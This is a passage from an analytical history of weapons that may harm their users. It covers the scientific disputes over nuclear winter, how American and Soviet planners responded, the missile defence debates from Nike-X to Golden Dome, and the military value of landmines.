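All these results start from an assumed amount of soot high in the atmosphere. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first nuclear weapons, questioned that assumption in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rising smoke, then passed the result to a climate model, instead of simply placing 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper air. In their simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. The remaining temperature changes were small, brief and mainly around the Arctic.

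*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the Los Alamos study with that of Mills's group and attributes their disagreement to how the researchers estimated the soot and what kind of fire they expected in a crowded city. Robock and others replied to Los Alamos in 2019. According to Existential Crunch, outsiders could not reproduce the Los Alamos calculations because the data and code were not easily available. The Los Alamos team in turn accused Robock's group of choosing pessimistic assumptions. It also reported a simulation with about 73 grams of fuel per square centimetre, seven times what TTAPS had assumed for inner cities. The simulation produced a firestorm, but the team still did not find large amounts of soot reaching the stratosphere.

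A third group, at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons design laboratory, simulated individual smoke plumes for the same 100-bomb war and fed them into a global model (Wagman et al., 2020, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*). The effect on the climate depended on the fuel. It was negligible for weak fires, which sent smoke only 2 to 4 kilometres up. Fires in dense cities would cool the Earth by 1 to 1.5°C, according to the popular science site ZME Science, which is close to what Robock's team had found in 2007.

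Livermore's results make it harder to explain the dispute by where the scientists work. They also expose a weakness in the original TTAPS calculation, in which suburbs supplied about nine tenths of the urban smoke. If suburban fires rarely lift smoke high enough, most of the urban smoke in the main 1983 case would not have reached the necessary height. The scenario of a smaller attack on 100 city centres does not have this problem.

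Moisture in the air also affects how high the smoke rises, because water vapour releases heat when it condenses in the plume. This heat can lift the smoke several kilometres higher. In Wagman's simulations, the plume was much lower in completely dry air. Condensing water can also wash soot out, but researchers do not know how much it would remove.

Wildfires provide a partial test. The National Academies' committee combined several satellite studies of the Australian fires and estimated that the fires produced about 7.5 million tonnes of smoke particles, of which about 1.1 million reached the stratosphere. That is 15 per cent, but the committee's method, which averages over the uncertainty in both figures, gives 28 per cent, with a margin of error almost as large. Either way, large fires can put a good deal of smoke into the stratosphere, and not all the Australian fires were intense enough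 to do so.

But the Australian smoke came from forests, and smoke from a burning city may behave differently. Researchers reproduced the rise of the forest smoke by assuming that only 2.5 per cent of it was black carbon. Some simulations of nuclear war have assumed pure black carbon, which heats up faster, rises higher and stays up longer. Nobody knows the proportion for a burning modern city, with its concrete, plastics and fuel tanks.

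### The state of the question in 2026

The National Academies' report is the most thorough recent review, but its committee did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It found that scientists understand fairly well how the climate responds to a given amount of soot, but know much less about how cities burn and how people would react. The committee recommended that the government organise comparisons in which several teams run their models on the same war scenarios, as climate scientists already do for global warming. Too few groups have studied the question, and many papers reuse the same simulations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

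The committee also proposed more realistic wars for such studies. The largest involves 2,000 warheads, compared with 10,400 explosions in the main TTAPS case. The others involve 400, 150 and one.

The United Nations General Assembly set up its own 21-member scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war in December 2024. The panel will report in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The last UN study of this breadth dates from 1988.

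Recent work has mostly traced further consequences without settling how much soot would rise. A 2026 study by Lamilla Cuellar and others found that the ground would freeze deep enough to disrupt drinking water across large parts of the Northern Hemisphere. At a meeting in June, researchers presented models in which staple crops in the Nordic countries failed almost completely for up to five years, according to *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) by Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists that works for disarmament. These projections start with a large amount of soot already in the stratosphere, so they cannot resolve the Los Alamos objection.

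### Sagan's unanswered strike

In a 1983 argument aimed at military planners, Sagan concluded that a first strike, a surprise attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used, could by itself cause a climatic catastrophe. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 land-based strategic missiles and the United States about 1,050, and each side also had bomber bases, command posts and submarine ports. An attacker would need two or three warheads for each target, or between 2,200 and 4,500 in all. Sagan put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe at very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads.

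The attacker would therefore ruin its own climate "even if the attacked nation does not lift a finger to retaliate". Sagan called this national suicide, and imagined a victory lasting about ten days before the cold arrived. In the sum B − H − R − S, he set R, the harm from retaliation, to zero and still found a loss. No other weapon in this history fits the strict definition so clearly. British commanders at Loos could still think their gas attack worthwhile even though gas drifted back and hurt their own troops, but no military gain could make up for the loss of a country's harvests.

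The argument is strongest for an attack that burns hundreds of dense city centres. If researchers have overestimated the soot from a large war tenfold, 15 million tonnes would reach the stratosphere instead of 150 million. By the formula, that would still block 17 per cent of sunlight, about three times as much as in the 2007 study of India and Pakistan. The loss of sunlight could be far smaller if the Los Alamos team is right that most soot stays low even above a firestorm.

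The argument is weaker for the strike Sagan described, because its main targets were missile silos and bases, and many American silos stand among farmland and brush. Sagan replied that many other targets, especially in Europe and Asia, lay close to forests or cities, and that thousands of large ground-level explosions would also raise enough dust to matter. But later research identified sooty smoke from cities as the main cause of nuclear winter, and warheads have since become fewer, smaller and more accurate. No study described here shows that a strike on silos alone, with today's weapons, would ruin the attacker.

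Even a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing the harvest could be enough for a planner to rule out a strike, because that loss would be far worse than the strike was worth. Given how much modellers still disagree, the chance is well above that for any attack that sets many large cities on fire. But a leader who expects an enemy attack within the hour will see much more benefit in striking first, and may accept the risk.

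The harm to the attacker also depends on the size of the attack. If only one side in the 2007 scenario had used its 50 bombs, they might have produced half as much soot, enough to block about 3 per cent of sunlight. That could cause hunger in many countries, but the attacker would suffer only part of that hunger, and might judge the strike worthwhile if the enemy could not retaliate.

Sagan saw that planners might respond to his conclusion by changing their nuclear weapons rather than giving them up. Small, accurate warheads that burrowed into the ground before exploding would start few fires, and several thousand of them might not trigger a nuclear winter. He warned that they would make the perfect first-strike weapon for anyone who believed the TTAPS results.

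## Nuclear winter: what military planners did with the research

Sagan publicized the TTAPS results before they appeared in a scientific journal. On 30 October 1983 he described them in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States, and the next day he and his colleagues presented them at a conference in Washington. *Science* published the paper on 23 December. That winter Sagan also explained how he thought governments should respond in *Foreign Affairs*, a journal for officials and scholars.

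### Sagan as a messenger

Critics complained that the publicity came before scientific review, and they were partly right. Other scientists had reviewed the work in Boston in April 1983, at a meeting that the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) lists as the "TTAPS Peer Review". But most climate researchers could not check the published calculations until December, after newspaper readers across the country had heard the conclusion.

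Sagan's campaign also involved Soviet scientists. On 1 November participants in the Washington conference held a televised discussion with colleagues in Moscow, and on 8 December Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield sponsored a joint forum of American and Soviet scientists. In *Foreign Affairs* Sagan thanked several Soviet researchers for "independent confirmation" of the theory. He was wrong to call it independent, because their confirmation turned out to rest on American models and data.

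In the same article, Sagan called for treaties on the size and targets of warheads, changes in first-strike policy and, above all, deep cuts in the world's arsenals, as Scouras and colleagues recount. His aim, which he called "elementary planetary hygiene", was to leave too few warheads to cause a nuclear winter, whatever leaders or machines might do.

Sagan's campaign got Congress's attention. Committees heard him and his critics several times in 1984 and 1985. In 1985 Congress ordered the defence secretary to review the science and its implications for policy, and then asked him to repeat it the next year. Another law required the government to hold talks with the Soviet Union about joint studies. Sagan was only partly responsible for this interest, since a committee had already held hearings on Crutzen and Birks's paper in September 1982, and the government was paying for research on the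 atmospheric effects of nuclear war before the *Parade* article.

But the campaign also gave people who disliked Sagan's proposals a reason to doubt his science. Some officials and advisers saw him as an enemy of nuclear weapons who had found a new argument. Matthew Meselson had avoided this problem in 1969 by writing sober papers for a few officials and leaving moral appeals to others. But Meselson had a friend in the White House and was arguing against a weapon that none of the armed services would fight to keep, while Sagan was arguing against the main weapon of both superpowers. If Sagan had worked as quietly as Meselson, he might have kept more of his standing with officials, but Congress would have had less reason to question them.

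His reputation mattered less at the Pentagon than one might expect, because Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger did not deny that nuclear winter was possible.

### The Pentagon's answer

In March 1985, Weinberger (1985) sent Congress its review, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*. He wrote that the issues "only strengthen the basic imperative of US national security policy", which was to prevent nuclear war. About six pages on policy covered deterrence, the modernisation of American strategic forces, arms reductions, missile defence and civil defence. He treated the theory as support for what the Pentagon was already doing. *Nature* reported on the review under the headline "Pentagon says yes, it may happen, but 'so what?'"

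Some people had suggested that the United States could relax, since fear of the cold would by itself deter Soviet leaders from attacking. Weinberger strongly disagreed: "we cannot lower our standards for deterrence because of any such hope". He argued that Americans could not know what Soviet leaders believed about the climate, or how that belief would affect them in a crisis. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wanted to rely on Soviet fear, but it does not address Sagan's main point, about what American warheads would do to the United States.

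Weinberger had a reason to avoid that point. A threat to retaliate works only if the enemy believes it, and the threat is harder to believe if the government making it publicly accepts that its own missiles would ruin its harvests. Scouras and colleagues think this is why the United States does not publicise the risk, even though nuclear winter should in theory make every attacker more cautious.

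Accepting the theory of nuclear winter also did not require anyone to give up the weapons. The smoke would do harm only if deterrence failed, and Weinberger based his whole policy on the assumption that it would not.

On 14 March Sagan and Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, testified about the review before the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs (1985). The published summary of the hearing records concern that the Pentagon had asked for only $2.5 million for research on nuclear winter, out of a budget of hundreds of billions. Other agencies were also funding some of the work. Still, if the Pentagon saw even a one-in-a-hundred chance that its main weapon would destroy the nation's food supply, it had good reason to spend far more on the research.

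### Smaller warheads, the same targets

Two analysts at the research institute RAND considered in more detail how war plans might change. Romero (1984), in *Nuclear winter*, asked what would follow if national leaders took the theory seriously, whether or not it was right. He expected them to stop assigning reserve forces to attack cities directly and to make each phase of a war much smaller, so that the war would last longer. Later, each side might move its forces to exploit the effect, presumably by putting missiles where an attack on them would produce more smoke.

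*Some policy implications of nuclear winter* (Gertler, 1985) argued that the United States would have one more reason not to use nuclear weapons in Europe, and its NATO allies one more reason to doubt its promise to defend them. Gertler also thought that the distinction between tactical and other nuclear weapons would disappear. RAND analysts usually wrote such papers in their own time and without rigorous review, so the two papers show what individual analysts were thinking, not what the air force planned.

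In 1991 Rueter and Kalil, in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, looked back over the debate and concluded that hawks and doves had both used the theory to argue for what they already wanted. The main proposals dealt with the smoke in quite different ways:

| Proposal | Who made it | How it deals with the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the world's arsenals to a few hundred or a couple of thousand warheads | Sagan | Leaves too few warheads to cause a nuclear winter |
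| Develop small warheads that burrow before they explode | Romero, as a long-term possibility | Each explosion starts fewer fires |
| Rely more on conventional weapons, and on nuclear weapons that kill mainly by radiation | Gertler | Less heat and blast to start fires |
| Build defences against missiles | Reagan | Fewer enemy warheads reach their targets |
| Keep and modernise the existing forces | Weinberger | Relies on deterrence to prevent the war |

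Reagan was already promoting the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles, when he began to cite nuclear winter in its favour. But to protect its own climate, the United States would also have had to hold back its own missiles. The main TTAPS case had 10,400 explosions. If each side had fired half the warheads, a perfect American defence would have stopped all 5,200 Soviet ones, but 5,200 American warheads would still have exploded on Soviet territory. That is more than twice the upper end of Sagan's range for a climatic catastrophe.

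Burrowing warheads dealt with the problem better, but they would also have made nuclear war easier to fight, as Sagan had warned. In any case, the Pentagon did not adopt such proposals. Rueter and Kalil noted that it was still seeking large warheads, such as those on the MX missile, and that its plans still called for attacks on cities. Romero had pointed out that many of the changes he described would come from technical trends older than the TTAPS paper. The move to smaller and more accurate warheads is therefore poor evidence that nuclear winter influenced anybody. Rueter and Kalil also listed several recent books on nuclear strategy that did not address the subject, including Weinberger's memoir of his years at the Pentagon.

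### The damage that planners did not count

American planners were badly placed to judge a theory about smoke, because for decades they had left fire out of their calculations. The sociologist Lynn Eden traced this history in *Whole World on Fire* (2004). When planners worked out how many nuclear weapons to use on a target, they counted only blast damage, even though everyone in the US Air Force knew that cities burn. American bombers had burned Tokyo and other Japanese cities in 1945, and fire had done much of the damage at Hiroshima.

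Eden traced this habit to the Second World War, when American air officers preferred to think of bombing as the destruction of particular buildings with explosives. After the war they hired specialists in how structures fail under pressure, who studied the ruins, measured blast in weapons tests and produced handbooks that rated each type of building's resistance to blast with a number. Planners could use that number to calculate the damage. They had no such number for fire, which experts thought depended too much on the weather and the buildings' contents.

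Because officers thought fire was unpredictable, they funded little research on it, and with so little research they had no method for predicting it. An officer who worried about fire had no number to enter in the calculation, so its effect went into the plan as zero. Nobody had to hide anything or even decide that fire was unimportant. By the 1980s some government physicists argued that they could predict the fires from large nuclear weapons well enough for planning, and that these fires would destroy a much larger area than blast. The Pentagon came close to adding fire to its plans in the early 1990s but then dropped the idea.

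Leaving out fire produced two errors. If fire destroys three times as large an area as blast, a planner who counts only blast may assign three times as many warheads to a city as he needs. He will also miss the smoke from all of them. The omission therefore made B look smaller for each warhead, which supported buying more, and it hid H. Legro's account of organisational culture predicts something like this, except that the officers Legro studied discounted evidence they had, while those Eden studied never collected it.

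The Pentagon's models still had a similar gap decades later. An article in Common Dreams, an American news and opinion site, cites a 2023 National Academies study that found the models concentrated on "prompt effects", which come soon after an explosion.

### What Soviet scientists told the world

In December 1984 American intelligence agencies assessed what Soviet leaders thought of nuclear winter. The leading Soviet researcher, Vladimir Aleksandrov, was a mathematician who had learned climate modelling on visits to the United States and had used a supercomputer there. His group in Moscow had about 20 people, and their computer needed about 40 hours to simulate one year. Aleksandrov said an American Cray would take eight minutes.

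Yet the group presented its first results in August 1983, only four months after the Boston review. The CIA considered this extraordinarily fast for Soviet science and credited Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist with powerful political connections who was vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The agency had a low opinion of the results. Aleksandrov's model used the equivalent of about 700 million tons of smoke, several times the TTAPS amount, and so produced much greater cooling than Western models of the same kind. Soviet scientists admitted errors in private but told the public that the effect was certain. The CIA concluded that the campaign mainly aimed to persuade foreign scientists, and through them Western voters, that the United States should reduce its arsenal.

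*Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (Goure 1985), a study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, came to the same conclusion from Soviet publications. In November 1983 Sagan had asked Soviet scientists for measurements from their old nuclear tests and large fires, and for the war scenarios they thought likely. They had sent Sagan nothing by the time Goure wrote. No Soviet scientist had publicly criticised the theory either, which was suspicious for a subject with so many unknowns.

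Soviet officials took a different tone at home. In March 1984 the president of the Academy of Sciences warned its members that a nuclear war could make the world uninhabitable, then told them to develop better defence technology. That July a civil defence journal instructed its speakers that knowledge of modern weapons "must not morally disarm our people".

Goure found no effect on Soviet strategy, but he used only open sources and conversations with Soviet scientists, and he conceded that a secret research effort might exist. Anyone using the same methods to study Soviet biological weapons in 1984 would have wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had none.

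Velikhov said he had personally briefed the Soviet foreign minister, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, so the theory of nuclear winter had probably reached the top of the Soviet leadership. The CIA still expected no change in Soviet weapons or plans, because the evidence was not yet convincing and Soviet leaders could see no sign that the United States was changing its own programmes in response.

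The analysts also explained why Soviet officials would be hard to convince. Soviet strategy relied on large, early strikes, which "would literally be suicidal" if the theory was right, so the officials would probably demand "exceptionally high standards of scientific proof", higher than anyone could meet. Winds might make the cold worse for the Soviet Union, since smoke from Europe and America would reach it before its own smoke reached the United States. The analysts suggested watching for larger food stockpiles, because civil defence officials who believed in nuclear winter would have to plan for about a year of survival instead of 30 days. They warned that if the Soviet government lost faith in nuclear weapons, it might turn to conventional forces or genetically engineered germs.

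### Castro, Gorbachev and the arms race

Evidence from after the Cold War suggests that some Soviet leaders took environmental damage more seriously than these studies implied. General Danilevich, who helped run the 1972 exercise that frightened Brezhnev, told American interviewers that Fidel Castro had pressed in the early 1980s for a harder line against the United States, including nuclear strikes. Danilevich said Castro changed his position considerably after the General Staff explained what a Soviet attack on the United States would do to Cuba's environment.

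This is stronger evidence than a speech, because the officers were speaking privately to an ally and had no foreign public to impress. But they wanted to calm Castro, and would have chosen whatever argument was likely to work. It is also unclear whether they were talking about nuclear winter. Cuba is about 90 miles from Florida, so fallout alone would have been reason enough to worry, and the conversation may have taken place before anyone had calculated the effect of smoke on the climate.

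In a 2000 interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard, Mikhail Gorbachev said that Soviet and American models had shown that a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter, and that this knowledge had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. The research could plausibly have reached him through Velikhov, who became one of his scientific advisers. Haas's theory of expert communities predicts this route.

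Those who think the theory helped to end the arms race rely largely on this testimony and on how widely people discussed nuclear winter in both countries. Gorbachev was well placed to know his own motives, but he was speaking more than a decade after the events. He also had other reasons to want fewer weapons, including the state of the Soviet economy and the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. Scouras and colleagues found "no definitive evidence" that nuclear winter had a significant effect on the arms reductions of the late 1980s.

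The terms of the treaties are evidence against the research having had a large effect. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules, or 12,000 together. Sagan's highest estimate of the number that could cause a climatic catastrophe was 2,000. Negotiators chiefly worried about the climate would have sought a much lower limit, or would at least have tried to limit attacks on cities.

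The influence of nuclear winter shows most clearly in public statements by Reagan, Weinberger and many Soviet scientists, but such statements are the weakest kind of evidence. Private documents show that officials knew of the theory, but none described here records a planner concluding that it made his own side's strike self-defeating. Target plans and budgets changed little. Both sides did destroy thousands of warheads after 1987, and behaviour is the strongest kind of evidence, but we have no private papers linking these cuts to nuclear winter.

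The dates also suggest why Soviet planners may have learned little from the theory of nuclear winter. The General Staff's own fallout studies had already alarmed its officers, so Aleksandrov's first model, presented in 1983, gave them a second reason for a conclusion they had largely reached. Gorbachev, who had not worked on those studies, could have learned more from the theory. It may therefore have affected his sense of urgency while barely changing his generals' plans.

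### Little interest from governments

After the Cold War most governments stopped paying attention to nuclear winter, and new studies of India and Pakistan from 2007 onwards did not revive their interest. In 2024 Scouras and colleagues reported that Congress had held no hearings on the newer research, and that they could see no interest from the government of any nuclear power, including India and Pakistan. They mainly blamed the end of the Cold War, but also the unresolved science, the early mixing of science with politics, and the lack of any remedy that governments thought practical. The end of the Cold War becomes a weaker explanation each year, because governments still show little interest in the research even though fear of nuclear war has returned.

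The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, has since paid for a National Academies review of the effects of nuclear war, published in 2025. In the first phase, the committee used classified information about the particles that explosions and fires would produce. It recommended that the agency coordinate work on better maps of what would burn in cities. If the agency does so, people inside the nuclear weapons establishment will be measuring the fuel that Eden's planners ignored. *Multi-Agency Cooperation Needed to Accurately Model Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Daniel, 2025) reports that the committee also found existing models of these effects incomplete and out of date.

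The nuclear powers have been less supportive of the United Nations panel. In November 2024, 144 states voted for it in a committee of the General Assembly. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reports that only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. China voted in favour, while the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, France and the United Kingdom had reportedly tried to persuade other NATO members to oppose the panel, but eight voted for it.

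A British Foreign Office spokesperson said that nuclear war would be devastating and added, "We don't need an independent scientific panel to tell us that," according to BritCham Singapore's *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel*. Weinberger had given Congress much the same answer in 1985. In November 2026, while the panel was still at work, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* called for a parallel effort to bring the panel's findings into policy.

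## Missile defence and landmines: judgements that were later reversed

In the 1980s Reagan revived the idea of missile defence, partly by citing nuclear winter. An earlier defence secretary had judged such defences self-defeating, and the United States had signed a treaty to limit them. Many governments later gave up anti-personnel landmines, and several have since reversed that decision. A reversal may mean that the first judgement was wrong, that the enemy has changed, or that people who never shared the judgement have taken office.

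### When a warhead costs less than stopping it

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 warheads. An interceptor costs $5 million, and the defender has to fire three at each warhead, so stopping one warhead costs $15 million and stopping 500 costs $7.5 billion. But if an extra warhead costs the attacker $5 million, he can add 500 for $2.5 billion. When he launches all 1,500, the defender stops 500 and 1,000 still arrive. The defender has spent three times as much as the attacker and gained nothing. If the interceptors fail, all 1,500 arrive, and the defender is worse off than if he had built no defence.

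The comparison comes down to a ratio:

cost ratio = (interceptors needed per warhead × cost of an interceptor) / cost of an extra warhead

If the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is above 1, the attacker can cancel the defence for less than it cost. Missile defence is then self-defeating in the wide sense, because the enemy's response cancels the benefit. But a rich country can afford a bad ratio against a poor one with a few missiles, and the argument fails if the attacker doesn't respond.

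### McNamara and the Joint Chiefs

In late 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to start building a system called Nike-X. The Soviet Union was putting interceptors around Moscow, and Congress had voted about $168 million to prepare for production. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued against it in a draft memorandum to President Johnson, the Defense Department's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966). His staff had estimated American deaths in a nuclear war in 1976, on the assumption that the Soviet Union did nothing in response to the new defence:

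| Defence | Investment in Nike-X | US deaths if the Soviet Union strikes first | US deaths if the United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond existing plans | – | 100 million | 80 million |
| Whole country lightly, 25 cities more heavily | $8.2 billion | 15 million | 15 million |
| Whole country lightly, 50 cities more heavily | $17.6 billion | 10 million | 5 million |

On these figures Nike-X looked well worth its cost, but McNamara called the assumption behind them "most unrealistic". The last column shows why. Soviet leaders wanted to be able to retaliate after an American surprise attack, and a defence that cut American deaths from 80 million to 5 million would largely take that ability away, so they would add warheads to restore it. McNamara expected the system to end up costing about $40 billion over ten years and to leave the country "no better off than we were before".

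The United States was already behaving as he expected the Soviet Union to behave. In an analysis for the State Department, Kitchen (1966) reported that the number of warheads on American missiles would rise from 1,400 to over 4,000 by 1972, and that Soviet defences were the main influence on the force's design. The system around Moscow was to have 96 launchers.

Kitchen also reported a new estimate that weakened McNamara's case. Earlier studies had found that an American defence would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the Soviet effort to overcome it, but the new estimate put the two costs at about the same. The estimate of Soviet costs included spending to protect missiles from more accurate American ones, so it did not measure only the cost of overcoming the defence. Still, McNamara now had to rely less on cost and more on his belief that Soviet leaders would spend whatever was needed to overcome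 it.

The chiefs thought Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives, according to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966). They also disagreed about the enemy. General John McConnell, the head of the air force, said at the same meeting that they were dealing with "the descendants of Genghis Khan", who understood only force, according to a State Department history.

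On 4 January 1967 Johnson heard from the Joint Chiefs and from his current and former science advisers (White House, *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967*, 1967). Jerome Wiesner, one of the advisers, held that no missile defence could protect the country from a Soviet attack. George Kistiakowsky and Herbert York were also there. Kistiakowsky had worked on the first atomic bomb and York had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, so the chiefs could hardly dismiss them as ignorant of weapons or squeamish about them.

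McNamara nevertheless softened his opposition. His draft of 2 December had advised against deploying Nike-X for any purpose. In a later version, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he accepted that a limited system costing about $4 billion might be worthwhile. Such a system might prevent all American deaths in a Chinese attack if China had no more than 25 missiles.

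### Lunch at Glassboro

In June 1967 Johnson met Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey, and asked McNamara to explain the problem over lunch. The National Security Archive describes Kosygin as "bemused". *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* summarises his objections. Kosygin thought that offensive weapons caused the tension in the world, and asked what mankind could gain from banning defences while those weapons multiplied. McNamara answered that he wanted to limit both. That afternoon Kosygin was "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Kosygin thought this was a commercial view of the matter.

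Kosygin had good reason to be suspicious. By Kitchen's figures, the United States had 934 land-based strategic missiles in 1966 and the Soviet Union had between 310 and 364, so an American proposal to stop building defences could easily look like an attempt to preserve that lead. McNamara also had to make his case over a lunch that broke up before he had finished. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, thought that the large audience had inhibited McNamara and that he had been much more convincing in private.

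Three months later McNamara announced that the United States would build a "thin" defence after all. According to the National Security Archive, Johnson had decided on it under pressure from Congress and the chiefs, and McNamara justified it by the threat from China to avoid speeding up the arms race with the Soviet Union. In the same speech he repeated the case against a larger system and, according to the press report *U.S. TO BUILD MISSILE DEFENSE BUT STILL WANTS ARMS CONTROLS*, warned of strong pressure to expand the thin one.

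### Scientists and the 1972 treaty

American scientists had been making McNamara's argument to Soviet colleagues since at least 1964, at the Pugwash conferences and in a smaller group led by the Harvard chemist Paul Doty. Most of the Soviet participants rejected it at first, but those who came to accept it could repeat it in Moscow without being suspected of protecting an American lead. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the party leadership in July 1967, a month after Glassboro, urging it to accept a joint halt to missile defences. The leadership did not let him publish his views.

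In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. The National Security Archive quotes Kissinger telling members of Congress that limiting defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". Kissinger, a Republican official, was making the same argument McNamara had made.

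Adler treats the treaty as a success for the specialists who had spread these ideas. A simpler explanation is that Soviet leaders feared losing a race in interceptors to a country with better computers and radars. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, because a government would sign the same treaty whether it accepted the cost comparison or expected to lose the race. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, so it had not concluded that all missile defence was useless. The United States closed its only site in 1976, within months of completing it.

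Both countries added thousands of warheads in the fifteen years after the treaty, although neither had a defence that could stop more than a few. McNamara may have been right that defences would drive up the number of warheads, but other things drove it up too.

### Reagan's programme and the American withdrawal

On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles useless. He hoped that lasers and other new technology would succeed where Nike-X could not. In 1985 his adviser Paul Nitze set the condition that any new system could be deployed only if adding to the defence cost less than adding to the attack. The government was now applying the cost ratio to its own programme. No system met the condition while Reagan was in office.

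This argument had shocked Kosygin in 1967, but Soviet scientists later used the same comparison to argue for restraint at home. Yevgeny Velikhov, who had briefed Soviet leaders on nuclear winter, led a group that recommended cheap countermeasures such as decoys, which would save the Soviet Union the expense of copying Reagan's programme.

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect the following June. A month before the announcement, Burr (2001) wrote in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* that the administration considered missile defence essential for "homeland security" after the September terrorist attacks. The threat had changed since 1972. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and Bush's officials worried about countries such as North Korea, which could build only a few missiles.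 McNamara's cost comparison had never ruled out a defence against such a small force. But many of these officials had disliked the treaty long before September 2001, and the attackers had used airliners rather than missiles.

The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia withdrew from START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2010 it agreed to limit its deployed strategic warheads to 1,550, far fewer than it had in 2002. But in 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as a response to the American withdrawal. Russia therefore responded mainly with new kinds of weapon rather than more warheads.

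### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a defence, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which means Russia and China as well as North Korea. The main new element would be interceptors in orbit, meant to hit missiles soon after launch. Because they would circle the Earth in low orbit, most would be out of range when any given missile took off. Wilkins (2026), in *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome*, cites a panel of the American Physical Society that estimated a need for at least 1,600 interceptors to be sure of stopping one modern solid-fuel missile. Even at an unrealistically low $1 million apiece, they would cost $1.6 billion, far more than a missile. Wilkins multiplies the 1,600 by the roughly 750 long-range missiles in Russia and China to get 1.2 million interceptors. That assumes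 the missiles would all take off at about the same time and from the same area, but even if only a few did, the defender would need far more interceptors than the attacker needed missiles.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system that fully met Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has put the cost at $185 billion over ten years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), he has said that outsiders do not understand the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on it.

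In September 2026 Guetlein said the programme would first focus on attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes against the country's leaders. The Pentagon plans to complete this stage by 2028, largely by connecting systems it already has, and a second stage with newer technology by 2035. Twelve contractors have passed the first of four tests for the orbiting interceptors, and flight tests are due in 2027. The first stage resembles the limited defence that McNamara thought might be worth its cost. For now the programme does not attempt a full defence against Russia, though Guetlein has not said that one would be self-defeating.

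Congress may narrow it further. The White House asked for $17.5 billion for 2027, nearly all of it through reconciliation, which lets the majority party pass budget measures alone, according to Federal News Network's *White House seeks $17.5 billion for Golden Dome* (2026). The House spending bill provides $398 million of that, House Appropriations Democrats note. In November a Republican-led Senate committee also cut the request sharply in its draft bill and warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). Guetlein had warned that the effort would probably end without the extra money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*.

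### Mines that killed the soldiers who laid them

An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or trips a wire, whichever side that person is on, and it may stay dangerous for decades. The army that laid it can lose men when it crosses the same ground again, or when the enemy digs the mine up and uses it. In 1967 the Australian army laid a barrier of more than 20,000 mines in South Vietnam but could not guard its whole length. Guerrillas lifted thousands of them and planted them on Australian patrol routes, where they killed dozens of soldiers. Those deaths count as blowback (H in the sum), although they happened only because an enemy moved the mines.

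In the 1990s the public worried mostly about the danger of landmines to civilians, but mines also threatened American troops. The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines* notes that sending soldiers to Bosnia, where the warring sides had laid many mines, drew Congress's attention back to the danger.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) questioned the military value of anti-personnel mines and had a retired British brigadier, Patrick Blagden, examine how armies had used them since 1940. The ICRC's *Anti-Personnel Landmines* concluded that armies had rarely used the mines as the law required, and that the mines had "little or no effect on the outcome of hostilities". Senior commanders from several countries met in Geneva in February 1996 and endorsed the findings unanimously. In 2004 ten serving and retired officers from eight countries, including Ukraine and the United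 States, reviewed the study for the ICRC and judged the mines unjustifiable under any circumstances.

The ICRC already wanted a ban, and it is unlikely to have chosen its officers at random. Its finding also concerned only whether mines change who wins a war, and a minefield that does not may still save the platoon behind it.

### Retired generals and the Ottawa treaty

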